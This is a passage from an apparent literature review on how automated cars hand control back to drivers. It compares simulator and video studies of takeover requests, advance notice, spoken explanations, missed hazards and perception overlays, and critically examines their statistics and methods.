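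Zhou and colleagues tested how closely gaze matches what drivers know about the traffic around them, using eye-tracking data from the 2020 clip experiment by Lu, Happee and de Winter. They gave each participant an awareness score between 0 and 1 for each clip, averaging how well the participant had reproduced the number, positions and relative speeds of the cars. A machine-learning model then predicted the score from eye movements alone. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.72, so gaze accounted for about half of the variation (0.72² ≈ 0.52). That is fairly good for a method that doesn't require questioning the driver. But the participants were all in their twenties and sat still in front of a precise laboratory eye tracker, so a camera in a moving car would probably do worse.

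Measures can also give opposite results. Meteier and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which drivers gripped the wheel sooner for a stationary obstacle ahead than for one moving in from the side, but rated their own awareness higher for the moving one. *Driver Situation Awareness for Regaining Control from Conditionally Automated Vehicles* (2025), a systematic review of 34 studies, lists 23 factors that influence awareness, including the design of the system and the driver's other task. Because the measures agree so loosely, a factor that affects awareness as measured by a questionnaire might have no effect in a freeze test.

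### Awareness, spare capacity and the hazard

Liang and colleagues used questionnaires and eye tracking to find out how much awareness contributes to a takeover. They trained a model to predict each measure of the takeover from the driver's age, experience, driving style and similar traits. Then they added either the driver's situation awareness or spare capacity and checked how much the typical prediction error shrank.

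| What the model predicts | Error reduction from awareness | Error reduction from spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Time to press the button | 9% | 3% (not significant) |
| Time to look at the road | 10% | 1% (not significant) |
| Takeover time | 6% | 12% |
| Hardest steering | 3% (not significant) | 10% |
| Hardest braking | 3% (not significant) | 13% |
| Minimum time to collision | None | 3% (not significant) |
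| Satisfaction with own takeover | 16% | 37% |

Neither awareness nor spare capacity significantly improved predictions of how close the car came to a collision, arguably the measure most relevant to safety.

The contrast between the two is also less clear than it appears in the table. The awareness questionnaire included spare attention (the attention a driver had minus the attention the task demanded), which is very similar to spare capacity, and Liang and colleagues did not examine how strongly the two correlate. Drivers also rated their ability after each takeover, so a driver who had just swerved may have rated herself less able because of the swerve. Still, Liang and colleagues cite other experiments with similar results. In one, by Agrawal and Peeta, awareness before the takeover had no significant effect on its quality, while mental stress made it worse.

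The kind of hazard may matter more than whether the driver is having a conversation or doing a memory task. Azimi and colleagues had 38 drivers take over when a pedestrian walked into the road and when a crashed car blocked a lane. With no second task, drivers took about 15 seconds from their first action to clear the pedestrian, but under 9 seconds to clear the crashed car. Having a conversation or doing the memory task changed these times by less than a second. A longer manoeuvre isn't always worse, since a careful driver might wait for a pedestrian to move, but drivers also braked harder and less evenly for the pedestrian.

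The pedestrian consistently came earlier in the session, so drivers had more practice by the time they met the crashed car. Azimi and colleagues acknowledge this flaw, and the practice effect in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues makes it a serious concern. They also start timing at the driver's first action, so they cannot detect whether a task delays that action. Meteier and colleagues found that counting backwards affected how soon their 88 drivers responded when taking over for a deer, a frog, a traffic cone and a can. The danger of the obstacle and whether it moved also affected response time, and movement affected awareness as well. Tests of explanations therefore need to use the same hazards with and without the explanation, and to balance their order. Otherwise a difference of six seconds between hazards could easily hide the second or so that an explanation might save.

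Azimi and colleagues also found, surprisingly, that drivers with nothing to do rated the drive as more mentally demanding than drivers doing the memory task did (averages of 3.9 and 2.7 for the pedestrian). The drivers without a task also showed more of the brief electrical skin responses that usually accompany arousal. Azimi and colleagues suggest that drivers watching an automated car wait tensely, and that a simple task can give them something to focus on. They also say that drivers may have neglected the memory task to watch the road. Under either explanation, drivers without a task do not represent relaxed, ready drivers well.

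### Improving the request without explaining it

A carmaker can change a takeover request without adding a reason, most simply by changing the signal. *Buzz Buzz*, Shivam Pandey's doctoral thesis at Rice University, reviews several experiments on this. In one, by Yun and Yang, a combination of sound, light and vibration worked best overall and a visual signal alone worked worst, presumably because a driver looking at a phone can miss a symbol on the dashboard. Vibration can also carry some information, as in a seat Telpaz and colleagues built to indicate where vehicles were approaching from behind. Drivers who had to change lanes right after taking over reacted faster with it and checked their mirrors more systematically. But more detail isn't always better. When Petermeijer and colleagues compared vibration patterns in the seat, drivers responded faster to a static pattern than to one that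 moved to indicate a direction.

The position of the display also matters. Earlier research found that drivers react faster to events on the road with a head-up display, which projects information onto the windscreen, than with a lower display. This advantage may disappear if the driver is looking at her lap. In *Your Interface, Your Control*, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) compared the two positions with 29 participants, and time budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds with another 37, who typed text or searched for items on a tablet. Based on the results, they propose takeover requests that adapt to the driver and the road. For example, a car in complicated surroundings with no immediate hazard would use the head-up display and a long budget, while a car facing a hazard in simple surroundings would use the lower display and a shorter budget.

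These proposals are drawn from experiments with fixed settings, and a car can only choose its time budget if it detects the problem well in advance. A sensible rule can also fail. Gomaa and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers responded rapidly to urgent signals on straight roads, but on bends responded more slowly to urgent signals than to non-urgent ones. Azimi and colleagues cite some evidence for adapting to the driver, from research in which alerts that responded to the driver's mental state improved takeovers.

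Advance notice has stronger support. In *Priming Drivers before Handover in Semi-Autonomous Cars* (2017), van der Heiden, Iqbal and Janssen tested the pre-alerts that Tabrez and colleagues discuss. Drivers doing tasks on a phone heard either a repeated burst of sound or increasingly urgent pulses before the usual request to take over. With both alerts, drivers turned their attention to the road sooner. The researchers thought the pulses were especially promising because they conveyed rising urgency.

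Lu's thesis includes a similar experiment with 41 drivers. Twelve seconds before a zebra crossing, the car asked the driver to watch the road. If pedestrians then crossed, it issued a takeover request 5 seconds before it would hit them. With the early request, drivers looked at the road and took over better than with the takeover request alone. They also reported less workload and more trust. In *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues had tried a related idea, having the driver monitor the car at a system limit without taking over completely. But according to Lu, they judged its benefit by comparison with their own earlier study, which is weaker evidence than Lu's direct comparison.

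The early request in Lu's experiment gave drivers about 7 more seconds to prepare, without having to name a hazard. If a car can foresee a handover, a plain early beep may therefore help more than a well-worded explanation given with the takeover request. A researcher who adds both an explanation and extra time cannot tell which one helped. The car cannot give advance notice, however, when a sensor fails suddenly or a deer jumps into the road.

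A car could also keep its driver informed throughout the trip. For the main experiment in *Buzz Buzz*, Pandey recruited 136 students, who played the phone game Fruit Ninja while a simulated car drove itself. Half wore an armband that vibrated in a different pattern for each of five situations: an accident, a traffic jam, roadworks, an animal on the road and a closed road. It vibrated 25 seconds before the car reached each one. Students with the armband identified 4.33 of the five situations on average, compared with 3.25 for those without it, and the two groups seemed to play the game equally well.

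The students had spent ten minutes learning the patterns and had then been tested on them, so the result mostly shows that people can recognise a signal they have just learned. They did worse on roadworks, whose pattern some of them confused with the one for an animal. They also looked up at the road less often than the others. This is an advantage for someone who wants to play a game, but a driver who relies on the armband could miss any hazard that has no pattern. Nobody in the experiment had to take over, and the steering wheel was not connected, so it is still unknown whether such cues make a handover safer.

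### What simulators leave out

Drivers cannot get hurt in a simulator. Azimi and colleagues caution that on a real road the driver has more to see, hear and feel, and that fear and the possible consequences may change how she reacts. It is hard to predict how, because a frightened driver might take over sooner than she would in a simulator, but she might also brake too hard or freeze.

Simulated drives are also short and eventful. Liang and colleagues' participants received each request within a minute, and Meteier and colleagues fitted four obstacles into 20 minutes. People in these experiments know that something is going to happen, and Liang and colleagues had told theirs to take over immediately when it did. A driver who has used her car for months without a request is in a very different position. Many participants are also young. The average age was 28 in Azimi and colleagues' study,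 24 in Meteier and colleagues' study and 19 in Pandey's main experiment.

Simulator experiments are also too small to study rare events. If a handover leads to a crash with probability *p*, and handovers are independent of one another, the chance of no crash in *n* handovers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose one handover in 10,000 ends in a crash, which would be a serious problem for a carmaker with a million cars on the road. An experiment with 466 takeovers, the number Liang and colleagues analysed, would have about a 95 per cent chance of producing no crashes. Researchers would need about 30,000 handovers for a 95 per cent chance of at least one. They instead use severe hazards and substitute measures such as hard braking, and have to assume that these are related to real crashes.

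Researchers can also remove unusual behaviour when they clean their data. Liang and colleagues excluded 16 takeovers in which the driver took control before the request or forgot to press the button. This is reasonable for modelling normal takeovers, but drivers who forget the button on a real motorway may be the ones who crash.

Simulator experiments are more reliable for comparing two kinds of takeover request than for measuring takeover times, because the simulator is equally unrealistic for both requests. This holds only if the lack of realism doesn't favour one of them, which it might when one includes an explanation. Participants who already expect a hazard have less need for a message about it, so simulators could underestimate how much an explanation would help a driver caught by surprise. They could also overestimate the benefit, because a participant who is in no danger may listen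 to a whole sentence that a frightened driver would not take in.

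## Simulator experiments that vary the explanation

The direct way to test an explanation is to give drivers the same handover with and without a reason and compare how they drive. Few researchers have done exactly this. Many asked people for their opinions after a simulated drive, and some only showed them a video. The results also depend heavily on when drivers were given the reason.

### Before, with or after the request

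Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?*, tested giving drivers a reason for the takeover and advance notice of it, separately and together. The 23 participants, aged 21 to 29, played the number puzzle 2048 on a tablet while a simulated car drove through a city towards roadworks. Near the roadworks, another road user did something dangerous, such as swerving between lanes. The car always requested the takeover with a beep 15 seconds before the roadworks.

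Each participant experienced four versions of the handover. One used only the beep. In another, a voice explained the situation straight after the beep. In a third, a voice asked the driver to watch the road 30 seconds before the roadworks and said that a takeover request would follow in 15 seconds. The fourth combined this advance notice with the explanation, also 30 seconds before the roadworks. Participants rated their workload after each drive and ranked the four versions at the end.

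| Version | Average rank (1 is best) | Time pressure (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Beep alone | 3.61 | 6.57 |
| Beep, then explanation | 2.83 | 5.53 |
| Advance notice, then beep | 1.87 | 2.48 |
| Advance notice with explanation, then beep | 1.70 | 5.35 |

Advance notice accounts for most of the preference. It improved the average rank by 1.74 places compared with the beep alone, and adding the explanation improved it by another 0.17. If drivers had no real preference between advance notice with and without the explanation, a difference at least that large would turn up about 65 per cent of the time. After Wiehr and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, the explanation after the beep did not rank significantly above the beep alone either.

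Some participants found the late explanation distracting. One understood from the beep that it was time to take over, "but then I forgot because the explanation distracted me". Four felt pressured or unsure. Eight participants complained that the early explanation took too long or contained too much information, although 13 ranked that version first.

The explanation was very long. It described a red car's lane changes, suggested that its driver might be ill or drunk, and then told the participant to take over before the roadworks. The English translation has 35 words, so at 2.5 words a second it would last 14 of the 15 seconds after the beep. The early version would have ended just before the beep, which may be why drivers felt almost as rushed as with the late one. A three-word explanation might have worked better, and Wiehr and colleagues recommend shortening the message. They reported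 what people liked but didn't report any measurements of driving, so we can't tell from their experiment what made people safer.

Pakdamanian, Kraus and colleagues (2022), in *Enjoy the Ride Consciously with CAWA*, measured driving, but with warnings that gave no reason. About 40 seconds before each takeover request, the car asked the driver to pay attention. In one session, the form of the warning depended on the driver's other task. For example, someone playing a phone game got a text message, and someone watching a film felt the seat vibrate. In the other session, a voice gave every warning. The 19 drivers whose data the researchers analysed took over more safely and were more aware of the situation when the warning suited the task. Both sessions included advance notice, so the study didn't measure the benefit of the notice itself.

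In a 2015 experiment by Walch and colleagues, drivers took significantly longer to grab the wheel when the car explained its takeover request as it made it. The drivers were watching a video, and the request came 4 or 6 seconds before the car reached fog. Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues (2024), who describe the experiment in *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that grabbing the wheel required no awareness of the situation. The explanation could therefore delay this response but could hardly speed it up.

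In *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021) add that drivers felt more comfortable with the fog alert, even though they took over later. They also mention an experiment on warning sounds in which a few participants waited for the sound to finish before taking over, which led to a simulated crash. Such drivers lose the whole listening time, which is the worst case in the earlier calculation of how much time a message takes away.

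Giving the reason after the takeover avoids this drawback. In a 2018 experiment by Körber, Prasch and Bengler, 40 drivers each took over three times, for causes that varied in how obvious they were. Half of the drivers received an explanation. They felt they understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers better than the other drivers did, but they did not trust or accept the system more. Their trust fell after a takeover for roadworks, while the other group's stayed the same. This may be a sensible reaction to learning of something the car could not do.

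Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation* that this explanation came 14 seconds after the request, and that Körber and colleagues did not check whether the drivers' understanding was correct. Matsuo and colleagues checked this in their own experiment. Their simulated car could not handle curves with a radius under 230 metres or fog with visibility under 40 metres. In nine of the first 13 scenes, the driver saw both fog and a curve, so it was hard to tell which had caused a request.

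The 45 drivers, all in their twenties, formed three equal groups. The car asked them to take over 10 seconds before it reached one of its limits. One group heard only "Take over!", spoken twice. The second group also heard the cause, as in "Thick fog, take over!", which lengthened the message from 2 seconds to 4. The third group heard the same message as the second and, after switching the automation back on, a 10-second explanation of the limit. For fog, the voice said that the car had difficulty recognising lanes and vehicles when visibility was 40 metres or less.

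After the drive, participants judged whether the car could drive itself in each of 13 situations. The median score was 9 for the group given only the request, 12 for the group also given the cause, and 13 for the group given the cause and the later explanation. Everyone had read about the car's limits in a manual beforehand, so the manual was evidently not enough for the first group. The test somewhat favoured the last group, because the voice had repeated the numbers that determined the right answers. Workload did not differ significantly between the three groups.

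In the final scene, the car approached a sharp curve without issuing a takeover request. Seven of the 15 drivers who had only heard "Take over!" in earlier scenes crashed, as did six of those who had heard causes, but only one of those who had also heard the later explanations. Twelve drivers in that last group took over before the automation switched off, compared with four in the first group and five in the second. Apparently, what drivers learn from earlier explanations can protect them even when the automation fails without warning.

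The groups were so small that a gap as large as six crashes against one would occur about 8 per cent of the time even if the later explanation had no effect. The drivers also had no other task to distract them. Matsuo and colleagues did not report how well drivers took over when asked to, so it is unclear whether "Thick fog" made those handovers safer.

The explanation can also come before the trip. Matsuo and colleagues cite work by Zhou, Itoh and Kitazaki in which drivers who learned the car's limits in advance reacted faster and succeeded more often at their first takeover. But drivers tend to forget such instruction after a few takeover requests, which is an argument for repeating the reason during the drive.

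### Which reason to give

Naming something on the road seems to help during the handover itself. In a 2018 experiment by Wright and colleagues, which Matsuo and colleagues summarise, young drivers heard "take over control", "crosswalk ahead" or "crosswalk ahead, scan for pedestrians". They were more likely to avoid a crash with "crosswalk ahead" than with either of the other messages. The longest message did worse even though it added good advice, which fits the prediction by Tabrez and colleagues that extra words don't help enough to justify the time they take.

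Matsuo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Borojeni and colleagues in which a strip of lights gave information about the surroundings, such as a roadblock, along with the takeover request. Drivers reacted sooner and had more time left before a collision. A driver can read lights almost instantly, without waiting for a spoken sentence to end.

A message can instead concern a fault in the car. In *Exploring the Impact of Interpretable Information Types on Driver's Situational Awareness*, Fu, Zou and Tan (2024) compared four displays after a simulated sensor failure. One gave no explanation, one gave the reason for the fault, one gave its outcome, and one gave both the reason and the outcome. Twenty people each tried all four displays while riding towards a junction at 50 km/h. The request to take over appeared 100 to 150 metres before the junction, or about 7 to 11 seconds at that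 speed. Fu and colleagues counted a takeover as successful if the driver then turned in the direction the navigation gave.

| Display | Successful takeovers | Self-rated awareness, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 of 20 | – |
| Reason | 7 of 20 | 3.75 points higher |
| Outcome | 14 of 20 | 5.05 points higher |
| Reason and outcome | 18 of 20 | 5.65 points higher |

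These are by far the largest effects in any of the experiments, and they suggest that a driver needs to know a fault's consequences more than its cause. But the measure of success is unusual. The navigation route and the explanation were both on the central screen, so drivers who spent longer reading an explanation were also more likely to notice the route. Turning the wrong way is also not dangerous in itself, and a driver could make the correct turn after braking far too hard.

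The best-known comparison of messages, by Koo and colleagues in 2015, concerned control passing from the driver to the car. Before braking by itself to avoid an obstacle, the car told the driver how it was acting ("the car is braking"), why ("obstacle ahead"), or both. Avetisyan and colleagues report that people drove most safely with both messages but also had the highest workload. With "how" alone they drove worse, because they tried to take back control without understanding what the car was doing. A driver who has to take over does not have quite the same need to hear that the car is braking, so only the result for "why" applies easily to handovers.

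Researchers are still studying this reverse case. *Explaining Authoritative Control Interventions in Automated Driving to Support Driver Understanding* (2025) describes a simulator experiment in which 46 people read one of three kinds of text message after the car had taken control away from them. The paper reports that the messages affected both how drivers responded and how they felt about it.

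*Designing Alert Systems in Takeover Transitions* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar division to real takeover requests. According to Avetisyan and colleagues, drivers found the system easier to use and more useful when it said what the car would do next, with or without the reason for the request. Avetisyan and colleagues thought this could improve takeovers but saw no direct evidence that it improved awareness or performance.

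They then tested situation awareness themselves, using messages based on Endsley's three levels. The 340 participants watched online videos of six puzzling situations, such as a car that stops for no visible reason until a pedestrian appears from behind a bus. One group got no explanation. A second group read what the car had detected, a third also read what this meant, and a fourth also read what might happen next. Half of the participants in these last three groups heard the text as well. Each video paused for three questions about the scene.

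All the explanations improved participants' answers, but the three amounts of content did not differ significantly in their effect. Some of the improvement may have come from participants reading the answers in the messages. In a training example, the correct answer to one question was "Pedestrian's intention to cross the street", which is very close to the wording of the pedestrian message. Participants trusted the car most when they had the first two levels, but they also reported more workload with those two levels than with the first level alone or no explanation. No participant received a takeover request, had another task or touched a steering wheel.

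Colley and colleagues also used a video, but theirs included a takeover request. The 225 participants, divided into nine groups, watched a car approach roadworks on a motorway. For eight of the groups, the video showed a takeover request 11 seconds before it ended. Some requests included only a countdown. Others added the reason ("Roadwork ahead"), or the distance and speed limit, or highlighted objects on the road itself. Half of the eight groups also heard a spoken message. Afterwards, participants answered four factual questions, including ones about the speed limit and the number of people at the roadworks.

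Naming the roadworks in the request made practically no difference to how many questions people answered correctly. Without speech, the group given a bare request and the group also given the reason both averaged 1.16 correct answers out of four. With speech, the averages were 1.12 and 1.20. The group that received no request at all averaged 1.72, perhaps because nothing distracted them from the scene. People did pick up facts that the display contained. When it included the speed limit, 16 of 25 people in one group remembered it, compared with 2 of 25 in a group whose display gave only the reason.

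This is weak evidence against explanations in a car. Participants had instructions to follow the whole journey attentively, so they had much less to catch up on than a driver using a tablet. They could also see the roadworks. And two of the questions were about details that a driver can safely ignore, namely the colour of the vehicle in front and whether the car had overtaken a truck.

*Designing Visual Signals to Support Situation Awareness Recovery in Conditional Automated Driving* (2024) describes a simulator experiment closer to that driver's position, because participants had been doing something else. It compared six visual signals that appeared when the car returned control. Signals with higher-level information about the surroundings significantly helped drivers recover their awareness. Avetisyan and colleagues got a different result, but their participants could watch the road throughout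 and may have worked out this information unaided.

The best content may depend on the driver's experience. In *The Impact of Autonomous Driving Takeover Assistance Information Design*, Xie and Yuan recommend that displays for experienced drivers concentrate on perception and comprehension, and that inexperienced drivers get different content. An experienced driver who sees a lane closing probably needs no help predicting what will happen to the lorry beside her. Fu and colleagues similarly found that awareness differed significantly between their displays among inexperienced drivers but not among experienced ones. However, they tested only 8 inexperienced and 12 experienced drivers, so the contrast could be a coincidence.

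The cause of the failure also matters. In *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues explained to drivers in a simulator that someone was attacking the car's systems, which may not be apparent from the road. In their preliminary results, the benefit of an explanation varied with the type of attack.

The car can also ask the driver questions instead of telling her something. Colley and colleagues describe work by Clark and colleagues in which the car asked questions such as "What colour is the vehicle in front?", which can raise awareness before a planned handover. The driver has to look at the road to answer, whereas she can hear "lane closed ahead" and keep reading. Questions take time, so this would only suit handovers the car can foresee well in advance.

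### Wording, voice and screen

Gundappa and colleagues compared short phrases with full sentences, but with drones instead of cars. Their online participants supervised a drone that flew itself until it met a problem, such as strong wind at high altitude. The drone's camera might show only a mountain, and someone who wasn't told about the wind could make things worse by flying higher to avoid the mountain. The takeover request therefore highlighted the relevant icons on the screen while a voice gave the reason.

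Participants chose the correct response more often with speech and icons together. Shortening the speech from a full sentence (3.2 seconds) to "Strong wind! High altitude!" (2.1 seconds) made them no faster or more accurate. The whole sequence allowed 10 seconds for the request and up to 7 more for the response, so saving 1.1 seconds may not have mattered. The result probably does not apply to a driver with 5 seconds left. It also provides little evidence about very long messages, since even the full sentence was much shorter than the explanation Wiehr and colleagues used.

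Highlighting each icon only while the voice mentioned it made people slower, although Gundappa and colleagues had also expected this to help. People may have had to wait for the voice to reach the second icon, when they could otherwise have looked at both immediately.

An explanation helps only if the driver notices it. *The Effects of Multi-modal Takeover Request on Distracted Drivers' Takeover Performance* tested four combinations of signals on 18 distracted drivers. It reports that a symbol with speech was the easiest to understand but hard to notice, while vibration with speech alerted drivers effectively. A sensible design might use vibration to get the driver's attention and speech to give the reason.

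Speech does not necessarily make people respond faster, though. Matsuo and colleagues cite two experiments, by Politis and colleagues and by Forster and colleagues, in which people preferred a beep with speech to a beep alone but did not respond significantly sooner. In Avetisyan and colleagues' experiment, adding a voice to the text slightly improved participants' awareness. Participants were more satisfied with the voice than without it only when the explanation covered all three levels, perhaps because it spared them a lot of reading.

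A display can also recommend an action. Eriksson and colleagues gave 25 drivers four visual overlays that ranged from bare information to a recommended action. The overlays did not change how soon drivers first reacted to the request to take over. This is unsurprising, because a recommendation helps drivers choose a manoeuvre, which they usually do after first reacting.

Software could also compose the message on the spot. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) cites work from 2025 that uses large language models to persuade drivers, while the car still has control, to adjust what they are doing besides driving. Nobody appears to have tested whether drivers take over better when a language model writes the takeover request. Unlike a fixed phrase, a model's message could mention a lorry only when one is in the way. But engineers could not check every possible message beforehand, and a distracted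 driver would struggle to notice a false one.

### What drivers ask for and what helps them

Drivers generally say they want explanations. Avetisyan and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wintersberger and colleagues in which people wanted to know about the car's upcoming manoeuvres whether or not they trusted it. Avetisyan's team took several of its scenes from Wiegand and colleagues, who explored when people need explanations for a car's unexpected behaviour. Shen and colleagues investigated which situations call for an explanation and how it should vary with the type of driver. According to Wiehr and colleagues, Shen's team also used a learning-based model to predict the need for an explanation.

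These studies mostly concern people trying to understand a car that is still driving itself, when they have time to be curious and listen to a long explanation. During a handover, they have to listen and act at the same time, so their general wish for explanations is a poor guide to what the takeover request should contain.

The experiments that collected both opinions and performance partly support this. Walch and colleagues' drivers were more comfortable with the fog alert but slower to take the wheel. In the video study by Colley and colleagues, participants with the most detailed visual display rated their own awareness significantly higher than people who got no request (22.5 against 16.0), but did not answer the factual questions significantly better. Only the visual request that gave no reason scored significantly higher for usability than no request.

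Drivers' opinions and performance agree much better about advance notice. Participants in Wiehr and colleagues' experiment strongly preferred it, and drivers in Lu's zebra-crossing experiment took over better with it. Comfort also has some value apart from performance, since a driver who finds the requests unpleasant may stop using the system. But a carmaker that chose its messages from a customer survey could easily end up with messages too long for drivers to use.

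Preferences about timing can mislead in the same way. Avetisyan and colleagues recommend giving explanations before the car acts, partly because two studies found that this builds more trust than explaining afterwards. However, trust is a doubtful goal for a handover. In Matsuo and colleagues' experiment, the group that crashed least had heard its full explanations afterwards, and those explanations taught drivers where the car would fail.

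### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from timing. An explanation in the last few seconds competes with the takeover, as it did for Walch and colleagues' drivers and for some of Wiehr and colleagues' participants. An explanation after the handover can improve only the next one. Averaging the two kinds of result would be misleading because they concern effects on different handovers.

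A long explanation makes the problem worse when it comes late. The message "Crosswalk ahead" helped drivers avoid crashes. A 35-word explanation about a possibly drunk driver made some people forget what they were supposed to do after the beep. The only direct comparison of short and long wording found no effect, but both messages were fairly short and drivers had plenty of time.

The remaining differences depend a lot on how obvious the hazard was. Colley and colleagues' attentive viewers could already see the hazard when they were told "Roadwork ahead", and fog is not hard to recognise either. Fu and colleagues found their large effects with sensor failures, which a driver cannot see. Matsuo and colleagues deliberately made the cause ambiguous by putting fog and a curve in the same scene, and naming the right cause improved drivers' understanding. This matches Kenny and colleagues' finding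 that explanations helped people only when the car's behaviour was surprising.

The effect of giving a reason is hard to isolate because the experiments differ in many ways at once. A message with a reason is often also longer, louder or more urgent than the plain request. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) describes a design that varies the sound, the use of a visual display and the information about risk independently, which produces eight kinds of request. With enough drivers, such a design could show the effect of the reason alone.

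The table lists the effects of adding a reason or giving more detail about it. A dash means no reported result.

| Study | When the reason came | Understanding | Trust | Workload | Awareness | Takeover performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walch and colleagues, 2015 | With the request | – | – | – | – | Slower to grab the wheel |
| Koo and colleagues, 2015 (car brakes by itself) | Before the car acted | Better with "why" | Higher with "why" | Highest with "how" and "why" | – | Not a takeover request; safest driving with "how" and "why" |
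| Körber and colleagues, 2018 | 14 seconds after the request | Better, self-rated | No gain; fell after roadworks | – | – | – |
| Wright and colleagues, 2018 | With the request | – | – | – | – | More drivers avoided a crash with "crosswalk ahead" |
| Wiehr and colleagues | With the request or 15 seconds before it | No significant change | No significant change | Only time pressure differed | – | – |
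| Colley and colleagues | With the request, on video | – | – | No significant change | No better when the request named the roadworks | – |
| Avetisyan and colleagues | Before the car acted, on video | – | Highest with two levels of content | Higher with two levels of content | Better | – |
| Fu and colleagues | With the request | – | – | – | Better, self-rated | More drivers turned the right way |
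| *Designing Visual Signals to Support Situation Awareness Recovery in Conditional Automated Driving* | With the request | – | – | – | Better with higher-level information | – |
| Matsuo and colleagues | With the request, and again after the handover | Better, tested | – | No significant change | – | Fewer crashes when the car later issued no request |

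## Experiments on missed hazards and wrong explanations

In most of the experiments so far, the car detected its own problem and gave a true message. Drivers on real roads can't count on either. In a silent failure, the car doesn't detect the problem, so it gives no explanation. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist will give the wrong explanation.

### When no request comes

At Level 2, the driver is responsible for noticing when the automation fails without warning, and people are not very good at this. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a review, describes an experiment in which the automation switched off this way and 75 per cent of participants could not keep the car in its lane. In another experiment, even drivers who were watching the road left the lane.

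A steering fault changes how the car moves. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues found that how quickly drivers responded depended on how severe the fault was. They also note that drivers in the laboratory respond within 1 to 2 seconds when the need to steer is obvious. When a car fails to detect a pedestrian, however, its motion doesn't change, so the driver has to work out from the scene alone that it isn't going to brake.

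A display can help by continuously showing what the car has detected and where it plans to go. The driver can compare this with the road, even when the car has not detected a problem. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested this with 48 drivers who supervised a Level 2 car in a simulator.

They divided the drivers into four groups of 12. One group saw the road scene with coloured boxes and labels around everything the car had detected: blue for pedestrians, red for vehicles and obstacles, and yellow for traffic lights and signs. Another saw the car's planned path as a green line covering the next 3 to 5 seconds of travel, with shading for the distance the car needed to stop. A third group saw both overlays and the fourth saw neither. Half of each group drove by day and half by night.

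On a loop through a city, the car missed six hazards and never requested a takeover. Three were in plain view, such as roadworks or a pedestrian crossing against a red light. The others were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car. Drivers had around 10 seconds between the first visible clue and the collision. For these hazards, the overlays left out the box that should have marked the hazard, drew the path through the hazard, or did both.

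### The missing box

Suppose the car is travelling through a town at 10 metres a second (36 km/h) when a boy steps out from behind a parked van 40 metres ahead. The van has a red box and a woman on the pavement has a blue one. The boy has no box, and the green line runs straight through him. Before she brakes, the driver has to:

1. see the boy, without a box to draw her eye to him;
2. notice that he has no box, although the woman does;
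3. notice that the green line neither bends around him nor stops short of him;
4. conclude that the car is not going to brake.

Hard braking from this speed takes about 7 metres, so the driver has 33 metres, or 3.3 seconds, to do all this and get her foot on the pedal. She would skip step 3 with only the boxes and step 2 with only the path.

A driver without the overlay also has to see the boy, but she then has to guess whether the car has detected him. The car normally brakes for pedestrians, so she may wait a second or two to find out. With the overlay, she can check instead of waiting. But the overlay doesn't help her see the boy in the first place (step 1), and it could make that harder if she has got used to relying on the boxes to spot pedestrians.

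### What the overlays changed

After each hazard, drivers rated their situation awareness on a questionnaire. Drivers with boxes alone rated themselves 0.61 points higher than those with no overlay and 0.45 points higher than those with both boxes and path. The overall average rating was 5.2. Adding the path therefore seems to have reduced drivers' awareness somewhat, which Wang and colleagues attribute to clutter or overload.

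Trust followed a different pattern. On ratings that ranged from 0 to 91, the planned path raised trust by about 16 points compared with no overlay, and the path with boxes raised it by 21. Boxes alone made no significant difference.

None of the overlays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over in time. The type of hazard and the light mattered much more. Drivers took over about 1.1 seconds earlier for hazards in plain view than for hidden ones, and about 0.6 seconds later at night than by day. (The paper's discussion describes drivers as more aware at night, but its own tables have them rating their awareness lower.)

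Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue from a path analysis that the overlays helped. The analysis splits an overlay's effect into an indirect and a direct part. In the indirect part, the overlay raises awareness by an amount *a*, and each unit of awareness raises the chance of a timely takeover by *b*, which gives an effect of *a* × *b*. The direct part is any difference the overlay makes between drivers with the same awareness. Here *b* was 0.512. The outcome is on a statistical scale where higher numbers mean a takeover is more likely, so the numbers are useful mainly for comparison with one another.

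| Overlay, compared with none | Effect on awareness (*a*) | Indirect effect (*a* × *b*) | Direct effect | Sum of the two effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.840 | 0.431 | 0.009 | 0.440 |
| Planned path | 0.638 | 0.327 | −0.342 | −0.015 |
| Both | 0.409 | 0.209 | −0.018 | 0.191 |

All three indirect effects were statistically significant and none of the direct effects were. Wang and colleagues conclude that the overlays worked mainly by making drivers more aware.

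The last column, which adds the direct effect to the effect through awareness, is less encouraging. The study does not report these sums. For the planned path, the gain through awareness and the estimated direct loss cancel out. For the boxes, the sum is positive, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the direct effect runs from −0.68 to 0.70, so the overall benefit could be large or zero.

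The estimate of *b* also has problems. Wang and colleagues assigned the overlays at random, so a difference in awareness between the groups is reasonable evidence that the overlays caused it. But they couldn't assign awareness at random, and drivers rated it after each event, so succeeding or failing may have influenced the ratings, as in Liang and colleagues' experiment. If success raised the ratings, the path analysis could give much the same results as if awareness had led to success. The analysis also uses a single value of *b* for all overlays, although a separate test found that the link between awareness and success differed between them.

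The measure of success was lenient too. Turning the wheel more than 10 degrees, or pressing the brake more than a tenth of its travel, counted as a success if it came before the collision. The simulator then skipped the rest of the event, so the experiment could not show whether the driver would have swerved into another car. Wang and colleagues recorded takeovers outside the hazard periods as errors, but do not report how many there were with each overlay. An overlay that made drivers so nervous that they constantly grabbed the wheel could therefore have scored well. The summary of results also covers only 218 of the 288 events expected from 48 drivers, and does not explain the gap.

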